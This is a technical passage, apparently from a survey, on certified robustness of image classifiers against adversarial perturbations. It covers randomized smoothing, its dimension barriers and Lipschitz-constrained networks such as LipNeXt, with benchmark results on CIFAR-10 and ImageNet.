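If an attacker moves the input from x to x + v, the noisy copies come from a bell curve centred on x + v. To bound the votes that class A can lose, the proof uses the base classifier that gives A the smallest share of votes at x + v, among all those that give A a share p at x.

This classifier may err on a share 1 − p of the noise around x. It does the most damage by placing its errors where the shifted noise is most likely compared with the original noise. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

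exp( (v·(z − x) − ||v||²/2) / σ² ),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v. The worst classifier therefore errs at the points farthest in that direction. It answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v and another class on the other side. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

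For a flat boundary, only the noise along v matters. The boundary is at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, because a share p of the noise falls short of it. The attack brings the centre closer by ||v||, so the share of A becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ||v||/σ ).

This stays above 1/2 as long as ||v|| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), and every other base classifier with the same p keeps at least as many votes. In the example, an attacker who moves the input by 1.0 can reduce A's share of the votes from 99% to no less than 63%, and must move it by at least 1.16 to reach a tie.

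The half-space also shows that the bound is tight. Any change longer than R flips the vote of some base classifier with the same p, so nobody can certify a larger ball without knowing more about f. If f is linear, smoothing leaves it unchanged, and R is the exact distance to its boundary.

The proof does not involve the number of coordinates, d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and noise with σ = 0.5 moves it a distance of about 194, more than 160 times as far as an attacker can move it within the certified radius.

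### Estimating the vote

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as the candidate A.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it chooses A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p that holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, output A with the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise, abstain.

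The second batch has to be fresh because the winning class in the first batch may have won partly by luck, so its count from that batch would overstate p. A certificate is false with probability at most 0.1%. This chance comes from the defender's own noise, so the limit holds however the attacker picked the input. In a test set of 10,000 images, sampling would produce at most ten false certificates on average.

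Sampling also limits the radius. If f answers A everywhere, the true radius is infinite, but 100,000 unanimous votes only show that p is at least

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Using 10,000 samples lowers this cap to 3.2σ, and using a million raises it only to about 4.35σ. Large certificates therefore require large σ, which makes the images harder to classify.

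On a graphics card of the time, certification took 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds per image on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by moving an input to a near tie, where the smoothed classifier's true answer is still correct but the procedure will usually abstain.

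### Better base classifiers

The theorem holds for every f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. Ordinary networks do this badly because they are not trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. On a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, with the best σ for each radius. No other kind of certified defence had worked on ImageNet at full resolution. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images, to 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 and 44% for the one used at 3.0.

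Later gains came mostly from better base classifiers. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) describe the main steps in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. In 2019, Salman and others applied adversarial training to smoothing by attacking the smoothed classifier and training the base classifier on the resulting adversarial examples. In 2020, Salman and others put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as f, so the theorem still applies, and the user no longer has to retrain the classifier.

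In a 2023 paper, Carlini and others replaced the specially trained denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and they learn to do this from images with many noise levels. The method finds the noise level that matches σ, runs the model once to predict the noise in the image, and subtracts it. Running all the usual steps would be slower and accumulate errors.

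*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports ImageNet results for this method with σ = 0.5. Clean accuracy is 74.4%, and certified accuracy is 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, both about 15 points above the 2019 figures. The classifier has 305 million weights and the denoiser 552 million, far more than the verifiers for certified training can handle. Smoothing can therefore benefit from general progress in image models.

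The denoiser's errors still matter because, after one denoising step, the image equals the original plus σ times the difference between the true and the predicted noise. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that denoised images moved further from the originals as σ grew, so the classifier received inputs unlike its training data. To address this, they use gradient ascent to find noise that the classifier handles badly after denoising, and train on that noise. They report higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

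### Choosing the noise for each input

A single σ suits some inputs and radii better than others. With 10,000 samples, σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.8, while σ = 1.0 destroys details the classifier needs to recognize many images. Choosing σ separately for each image could help, but the proof would no longer apply, because it assumes the same σ for the original and changed inputs, and an attacker who changes the input might also change σ.

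In high dimensions, even a small change in the noise width σ is a problem. The length of the noise vector is close to σ√d and typically varies by only about 0.7σ. For CIFAR-10, raising σ by 5% adds about 2.8σ to the length, so a worst-case base classifier can detect the new noise level from the length alone and change its output. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that estimating the runner-up's share separately does not solve this problem.

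Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by letting σ take only a few values and certifying that it doesn't change near the input. Suppose that σ(x) is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and that the ordinary certificate for this noise level has radius R_c. Then the prediction is constant within

min(R_σ, R_c).

Inside the smaller ball, the classifier is identical to one with a fixed σ, so the original theorem applies. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in the proof language Lean.

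Certification has two stages. The first uses a smoothed classifier, always with noise of 1.0, to choose a noise level such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and certifies that choice with radius R_σ. The second classifies the image using the chosen noise level and gives radius R_c. Each stage may fail with probability 0.0005, so the total remains 0.001. In one example, splitting the error probability this way reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

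To train the first stage, Sun and colleagues estimate the certified radius of every training image at each noise level, using only 100 samples. The training target gives more weight to levels with larger radii, so a choice nearly as good as the best one is penalized only slightly. They then fine-tune the image classifier at the noise levels the first stage selects.

The first table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, by l_2 radius. The fixed-noise rows use diffusion denoising without fine-tuning. Multiscale, by Jeong and Shin, tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that gives a certificate.

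| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 | 4.89 |
| Multiscale | 76.51 | 39.15 | 28.46 | 15.95 | 7.91 | 5.31 |
| Dual smoothing | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 | 6.65 |

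For ImageNet, dual smoothing chooses between two noise levels:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The paper's main reported gains, such as 17.1% at radius 1.0 on ImageNet, are relative improvements over Multiscale. On CIFAR-10, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even without fine-tuning. On ImageNet, one of the two fixed levels beats dual smoothing at every radius. A user who knows in advance which radius matters is probably better off with the best fixed level. Dual smoothing is for users who need a single classifier with reasonable certificates at both small and large radii. On CIFAR-10,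 it beats a fixed σ of 1.0 at every radius, and its clean accuracy is 22 points higher.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. Training takes more computation on ImageNet, where estimating the radii of the training images took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

### Cheaper certificates

Most of the computation in certification comes from running the network thousands of times. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a surrogate that estimates the radius, lists earlier ways to save samples, such as using fewer on easy inputs or reusing results from related classifiers. Taking fewer samples for every input also helps. A thousand unanimous votes certify a radius of about 2.46σ, which is about a third smaller than the largest radius possible with 100,000 samples. Networks built with a fixed Lipschitz constant need no sampling for their l_2 certificates,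 but fixing the constant restricts how the network can be designed.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the certification step to a single run of the network by giving up the guarantee for individual inputs. Their proxy approves a prediction if a score that is quick to compute, such as the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the input, exceeds a cut-off. They set the cut-off using unlabelled calibration images from the same distribution as future inputs. The guarantee is that, at most 5% of the time on average over future inputs, the proxy approves a prediction that an attack has changed.

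One version of the calibration applies the smoothing theorem to the error rate. At radius 0.14 and σ = 0.5, an attack can raise a 2.7% chance of error under noise to at most 5%. So it is enough to choose a cut-off that keeps errors on noisy calibration images below about 2.7%, with a small allowance for the limited number of images.

In an ImageNet experiment with these settings, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of images, using 2,000 network runs per image. The proxy approved 56.1% using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. A combined version, which uses ordinary smoothing when the proxy does not approve an image, approved 72.4% with an average of 829 runs. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%.

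If the proxy approves 56% of inputs and 5% of all inputs are false approvals, about 9% of approvals are false. The guarantee is also an average, so it doesn't cover any particular image or class. An attacker who can choose the starting image as well as how to alter it could concentrate on images where the proxy fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that most inputs to a deployed system are not adversarial. That is a good reason to accept an average guarantee in some applications, but not where one deliberate failure would do serious harm.

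Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, still compute a radius for each input but replace the noisy runs with an approximation. They treat most of the network as linear around x, calculate how Gaussian noise would spread through it, and sample class probabilities from the resulting distribution. This sampling takes little compute because it doesn't require running the network again. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, the method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

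Lin and colleagues argue theoretically that the certificates are valid, but the confidence bound is computed from samples of the approximate distribution rather than the network's actual answers, so its validity depends on how good the approximation is. A linear approximation is accurate for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 14. Ordinary smoothing doesn't rely on this approximation because it samples the network itself.

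Some changes to the voting procedure invalidate the certificate. For example, a system may discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count only the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting label A's share of the remaining votes into the usual formula can give a false radius. The theorem bounds the probability that the network keeps a copy and labels it A, but A's share is this probability divided by the probability of keeping a copy, which also changes when the input moves.

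Khilji and colleagues' simplest example has one coordinate and σ = 1. The system labels noisy values below −1 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. At x = −0.1, label 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the winning label changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away. Using the two labels' shares of all votes, including the discarded ones, gives the correct radius of 0.1 without any extra network runs. They also found real label changes inside such false radii for a published filter.

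### The dimension barriers

These certificates cover l_2 changes. For l_infinity changes, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give the conversion. An l_infinity ball of radius ε fits inside an l_2 ball of radius ε√d, so the certified l_infinity radius is

R / √d.

For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, a radius of 1.16 becomes 0.0030, or about 0.76/255. Ordinary image files store colours in steps of 1/255, so this guarantee doesn't cover even a one-step change in a colour value.

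On CIFAR-10, an l_infinity limit of 8/255 corresponds to an l_2 radius of 1.74. Dual smoothing certifies 8.8% of images at radius 1.75, while the best interval-based networks certify about 36% at 8/255. The difference is smaller at 2/255, which corresponds to an l_2 radius of 0.43. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies 57% at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, and interval-based training certifies about 66% at 2/255.

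Changing the type of noise does not do for l_infinity what Gaussian noise does for l_2, and three papers from 2020 show why. It does work for l_1 changes, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, one of the three papers, Yang, Duan and colleagues used uniform noise and an improved training method to certify 39% of ImageNet images at an l_1 radius of 4, up from 14% with the earlier Laplace noise.

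*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) requires the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. The noise must then look almost the same after any allowed shift, because otherwise a base classifier could tell shifted from unshifted noise and give different answers. The longest allowed shifts have length ε√d, and about d/2 of them can be chosen at right angles to one another. The noise has to spread over a distance of order ε√d in each of these directions, so its standard deviation in nearly every coordinate must also grow like ε√d. Certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is therefore almost the best possible method of this kind.

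Certifying a 224-pixel photograph at an l_infinity radius of 8/255 with p = 0.99 requires Gaussian noise with σ = 5.2, about five times the full range from black to white. The photograph may still be recognisable, because, as Cohen and colleagues observe, images tolerate more noise at higher resolution. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels turns it into a 32-pixel thumbnail and reduces the noise to about 0.75, the same level a CIFAR-10 image needs at that radius. The barrier limits the radius for a given amount of noise, but extra pixels can make more noise tolerable. Even so, the thumbnail is hard to classify at that noise level, as the CIFAR-10 results show.

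Kumar and colleagues consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. The attacker adds the same amount to every coordinate, and the worst base classifier looks only at their sum. A sum of many independent values is nearly Gaussian whatever the individual distributions are, so the limits of Gaussian noise largely carry over. If the shares of the two leading classes are p and q, the l_infinity radius is at most

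σ / (2√(2d)) × ( 1/√(1 − p) + 1/√q ).

In the example with σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, this is about 2.3/255, three times what Gaussian noise achieves. Kumar and colleagues also proved a tighter bound for a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise.

The result of Yang and colleagues is the most general. It allows the noise to depend on the input in any way, as long as some base classifier can still tell distant inputs apart after the noise is applied. Even so, when p stays fixed, the l_infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, and the l_2 radius can't grow with d.

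All three results concern certificates that must hold for any base classifier with the same class probabilities under noise, so they don't show that smoothed networks are vulnerable at larger radii. Yang and colleagues list two possible ways around their theorem. One is to collect more information about the base classifier. The other is to use the structure of problems with many classes, but existing methods consider only the two leading classes, so the theorem still applies to them.

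### Using more information about the classifier

Measuring the vote at a second noise level can rule out the worst case, in which the base classifier is a half-space. If p = 0.99 at σ = 0.5, a half-space's boundary lies 1.16 away, and raising σ to 1.0 would reduce the share of votes for A to 88%. If the measured share is 95% instead, the classifier isn't a half-space and the true radius must be larger than 1.16. The deployed vote can still use σ = 0.5, so the extra measurement doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

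*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea by comparing the usual certificate with a perfect one, which would use complete knowledge of the base classifier. For uniform noise in a ball, the gap can be extreme. Suppose the base classifier answers B only inside a very narrow cone with its tip at x. The smoothed classifier is then almost certain to answer A, even after an attack. But in high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so a small shift moves most of the noise to points outside the original ball. The usual certificate uses no information about these points, so it must count them all as B. The share it guarantees for A therefore tends to zero as the number of coordinates grows.

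This underestimation also occurs in trained networks. For uniform noise, the usual certificate is too small whenever the share of the predicted class rises with the noise radius. Ettedgui and colleagues found this for nearly half of the correctly classified images when they tested networks that Yang and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10.

They also proved that measurements with enough different noise distributions can approximate the perfect certificate as closely as desired. In the proof, they cover the space with a fine grid and measure the base classifier's answers in each cell to locate its boundary. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, which makes the general method infeasible for images. Prior knowledge about the shape of the boundary can greatly reduce the number of measurements, but nobody has such knowledge for a typical image network.

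The practical attempts have gained little for the computation they require. A 2019 method by Dvijotham and others uses the full distribution of the base classifier's outputs. According to Ettedgui and colleagues, its certificates are only slightly better than the usual ones, and according to Yang and colleagues, it takes 100 times as long to run as methods that use only p. Mohapatra and others obtained larger radii from derivatives of the smoothed classifier, as did Levine and others, but estimating even first derivatives takes an extremely large amount of computation. Diffusion denoising and dual smoothing still compute each radius as σΦ⁻¹(p), so the 2020 barriers apply to both.

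## Networks built with a fixed Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance ε moves its list of class scores by at most Lε. The scores at an input therefore give a minimum distance an attacker must move it to change the prediction, so certifying the prediction takes a single run of the network, with no verifier or sampling.

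### A certificate from one run

The margin is the highest class score minus the second highest. To change the prediction, an attacker has to bring it down to zero. The most efficient way is to lower the top score by some amount t and raise the runner-up by t. This reduces the margin by 2t and moves the list of scores a distance of √2 t. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 for each unit that the scores move, and by at most √2 L for each unit that the input moves. The certified radius is

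R = margin / (√2 L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.4, the certified radius is 0.283. This is just above 72/255, or 0.282, one of the three standard test radii for CIFAR-10 (the others are 36/255 and 108/255). An l_2 change of 72/255 can shift one colour value by 72 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.3 steps each.

### Why ordinary networks get useless constants

An ordinary ReLU network also has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that the problem is intractable even for very simple networks whose output is a convex function of the input.

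An easy upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. ReLU has constant 1, and the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix W stretches any vector. The product is usually far too high, because different layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but the two together leave every input unchanged and have constant 1. With twenty such layers, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times too small.

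Tighter estimates help somewhat. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) bounds the constant separately around each input, and its certified radii were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the trivial bound. But no estimate can certify a network that really is sensitive. In a plot by Brau and colleagues, the margin of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from one image. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

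Orthogonal weight matrices remove the looseness that comes from multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the weight matrices. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation or reflection does, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its constant is exactly the product of the individual constants. Only the activations between the layers can still make the bound loose.

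### Building orthogonal layers

Ordinary gradient descent would destroy orthogonality at its first step. Most methods therefore let it adjust an unrestricted matrix B and compute the layer's weights from B. Two of the main methods start from A = B − Bᵀ, which changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. The Cayley transform then gives

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The transpose of Q is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). When it multiplies Q, the factors cancel, leaving the identity, so Q is orthogonal. For example, if A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then Q has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees.

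The second method uses the matrix exponential,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ...

This is orthogonal because exp(−A) is both its inverse and its version with rows and columns swapped.

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid inverses and long series. They divide each column of B by the square root of the sum of its absolute inner products with every column, including itself. The resulting layer never stretches a vector. If the columns are at right angles, each sum is just the column's own squared length, so every column ends up with length 1 and the matrix is orthogonal. Otherwise the layer shrinks some directions. In experiments, training brought these layers close to orthogonality anyway.

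Image networks complicate this because they use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. Each position has several channels, such as red, green and blue. In *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, Trockman and Kolter (2021) used a Fourier transform to split the convolution into one small matrix for each frequency, then applied the Cayley transform to each matrix. For an image of 32 by 32 positions, that means inverting 1,024 matrices per layer at every training step.

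### Why ReLU is a poor activation here

ReLU erases differences between negative values. Later layers in an ordinary network can compensate by amplifying the remaining differences, but layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot.

For example, an ordinary network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), which multiplies distances by √2, and the final sum can multiply them by another √2. Scaling each layer down to a Lipschitz constant of 1 turns the output into |x|/2, so the slope is half of what the constraint allows and the margins are half as large.

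Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved a general version in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. Suppose no weight matrix stretches any vector, and the activation acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the network's output has slope 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear. They recommend activations that sort their inputs. The simplest, MinMax, takes two neurons and outputs the larger value, then the smaller. Sorting only reorders numbers, so a small change in the inputs produces a change of the same length in the outputs. The absolute value works equally well because it only changes signs, and a rotation by 45 degrees before and after turns it into MinMax.

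ReLU does work in a layer that also passes on its input, since x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that networks of such layers can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

### LipNeXt: learning orthogonal matrices directly

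Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million weights, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained networks with up to two billion. They do not compute an orthogonal matrix from an unrestricted one. Their optimizer changes the orthogonal matrix X itself:

new X = X exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small matrix that the optimizer derives from the gradient and that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. Both factors are orthogonal, so the new X is orthogonal as well.

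Computing the exponential exactly at every step would take too long, so Hu and colleagues approximate it when Δ is small. It usually is, because large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001. If the size of Δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, they use only I + Δ + Δ²/2. They add one or two more terms for sizes up to 1 and compute the full exponential above that.

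In the shortest version, multiplying I + Δ + Δ²/2 by its transpose gives I + Δ⁴/4 instead of I. When Δ has size 0.05, one update increases the squared length of a vector by at most 1.6 parts in a million. Updates never decrease the length, so their errors do not cancel, and a thousand updates could add up to 0.16%. The optimizer therefore replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data. This correction takes a lot of computation, but it is practical once per pass.

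To steady training, the optimizer also periodically returns to an earlier X and applies only half of the changes made since. Removing either this step or the correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

These matrices mix the channels at one position, but a network that recognises shapes also has to combine neighbouring positions. LipNeXt does this by moving channels. One sixteenth of the channels move one position to the left, and the same share move right, up and down. Values that leave the image on one side come back on the other. The other three quarters stay in place. A shift has no weights to learn, and it preserves length because it only reorders numbers. Each layer computes

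activation( M Rᵀ shift( R (x + p) ) + b ).

R and M are learned orthogonal matrices, and R determines which combinations of channels are shifted. The learned numbers p differ from position to position, which gives the network information about location in the image. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without the shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted.

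Hu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around the edges. Such a convolution preserves the length of every input vector only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution then only shifts its input and possibly flips the sign.

A small one-dimensional kernel that preserves lengths can have only one nonzero entry. To preserve lengths, a kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself. If it has at least two nonzero entries, a copy can be shifted so that its first nonzero entry lines up with the original's last. No other nonzero entries overlap, so the inner product is the product of two nonzero numbers and cannot be zero.

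The published theorem omits a necessary limit on kernel size. On a ring of four pixels, for example, the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 preserves every length but is not a shift. The omission does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, because shifts always preserve length, and the theorem does hold for the usual 3 by 3 kernels. It does not cover convolutions that mix channels, such as those of Trockman and Kolter.

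Orthogonal layers guarantee a certificate, but it can be small, so training also has to widen the margins. A common method is to subtract about √2 L ε from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss. The loss is then low only if the correct class's original score exceeds the others by at least that much. LipNeXt uses a refined version that adapts the amount subtracted to the class with the closest score.

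### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracy in per cent, with certified accuracy listed by l_2 radius. LiResNet and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks. For the last four rows, the training set also included images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
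| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Cayley, generated data | 68 million | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
| BRONet, generated data | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated data | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
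| LipNeXt, generated data | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from training on generated images, which raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-weight LipNeXt network at radius 72/255 by 9.2 points. Without these images, going from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, a case of robust overfitting. With them, a network with the 2021 Cayley layers comes within two points of the largest LipNeXt network's certified accuracy at 72/255, using less than a seventh as many weights.

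This makes it hard to credit the architecture for the gains, although the certificates are just as valid. It is less clear how far extra data can raise certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, each further gain would require twice as many new images as the one before.

### ImageNet, and a comparison with smoothing

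On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii 36/255 and 1, without generated data. At radius 1, the network with two billion weights has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, while LiResNet, with 51 million weights, has 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt network has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. BRONet, which has 86 million weights and was trained with generated data, has 40.7% certified accuracy at the same radius.

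Making networks larger still improves certified accuracy, though slowly. Going from one to two billion weights added 1.3 points at radius 1. In tests on 400 of the 1,000 classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of a plateau. Using more than 64 layers did not help.

Smoothing does much better at radius 1. With diffusion denoising it certifies 52.4% of ImageNet photographs, and even the original 2019 method certified 37%. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, while smoothing certifies 57.0% at 0.5 but has lower clean accuracy.

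Lipschitz certificates are deterministic, while each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical. The user can choose a smaller chance, though, which weakens the objection. With 100,000 samples, reducing the chance to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Certifying an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels took less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than smoothing.

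Their certificate also limits how many pixels' predicted classes an attacker can change at once. Each pixel has its own class scores, so the squared distances needed to flip different pixels' predictions add up. If every pixel has a certified radius of 0.1, an attacker with a total budget of 0.2 can flip at most four predictions, because 4 × 0.1² = 0.2².

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines the approaches by adding random noise inside a Lipschitz network. It reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, compared with 26.1% for ordinary smoothing.

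### Does the constraint itself cost accuracy?

A clean accuracy of 41% is too low for most uses of an ImageNet classifier. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) points out that tightly controlling the Lipschitz constant limits what a network can express, so even a network with many weights may fail to fit its training data.

A function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still make the same predictions as any two-class classifier and give the exact robust radius at every input. One such function is the signed distance from the input to the classifier's decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its constant is 1 because moving the input by some distance cannot change its signed distance to the boundary by more than that. Its absolute value is the robust radius.

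Smoothed classifiers are Lipschitz functions too, including those that certify 52.4% of ImageNet at radius 1. If p is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to class A, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, as Brau and colleagues explain. Φ⁻¹(p) is zero when the vote is tied, so the distance to a tie is at least σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the usual smoothing certificate. The gap between 22.4% and 52.4% comes from the networks and how researchers train them, not from the bound on the constant. No one knows how large a network would have to be to close it. Size may help partly because of the law of robustness, a theorem that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more weights than merely fitting them.

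After training, dividing all scores by the same number changes no certificate, because the margin and L shrink together. But the choice of L matters during training, because a low L limits how confident the network can become. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts L after each pass through the data, lowering it if the network is more confident than its accuracy on held-out images justifies and raising it if the network is not confident enough. In one experiment the best value was about 32, not the customary 1. The method gives users a principled default for L, but they still have to trade accuracy against robustness.

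### Attention

Most of the largest current models are transformers, which rely on attention. An attention layer replaces each token (a patch of an image or a piece of text) with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on products of pairs of tokens. The larger the tokens' values, the more a small change in one token can alter the average, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

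Replacing the dot products in attention with squared distances gives a finite constant, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt keeps the layout of a transformer but replaces attention with shifts, as *LipShiFT* did (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025). It is not known whether shifts can replace attention in tasks that depend on it more heavily, such as language.

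### When the computed constant is wrong

If L is too small, the certified radius is too large. Some Lipschitz networks risk this because they estimate each layer's constant with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below and gives too small a value if stopped early. Tobler and others exploited flaws of this sort in a published certifier, which then certified a network as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius within which adversarial examples were common. LipNeXt does not need such estimates because it uses orthogonal matrices, which have a constant of exactly 1.

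Rounding is harder to avoid, and Lipschitz bounds are not always conservative enough to absorb it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates from a certifier whose own calculations were exact. Their radii were at most about two millionths when the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, and ranged from 0.0004 to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic. At the standard radii, a search found no false certificates for test images on normally trained 32-bit networks.

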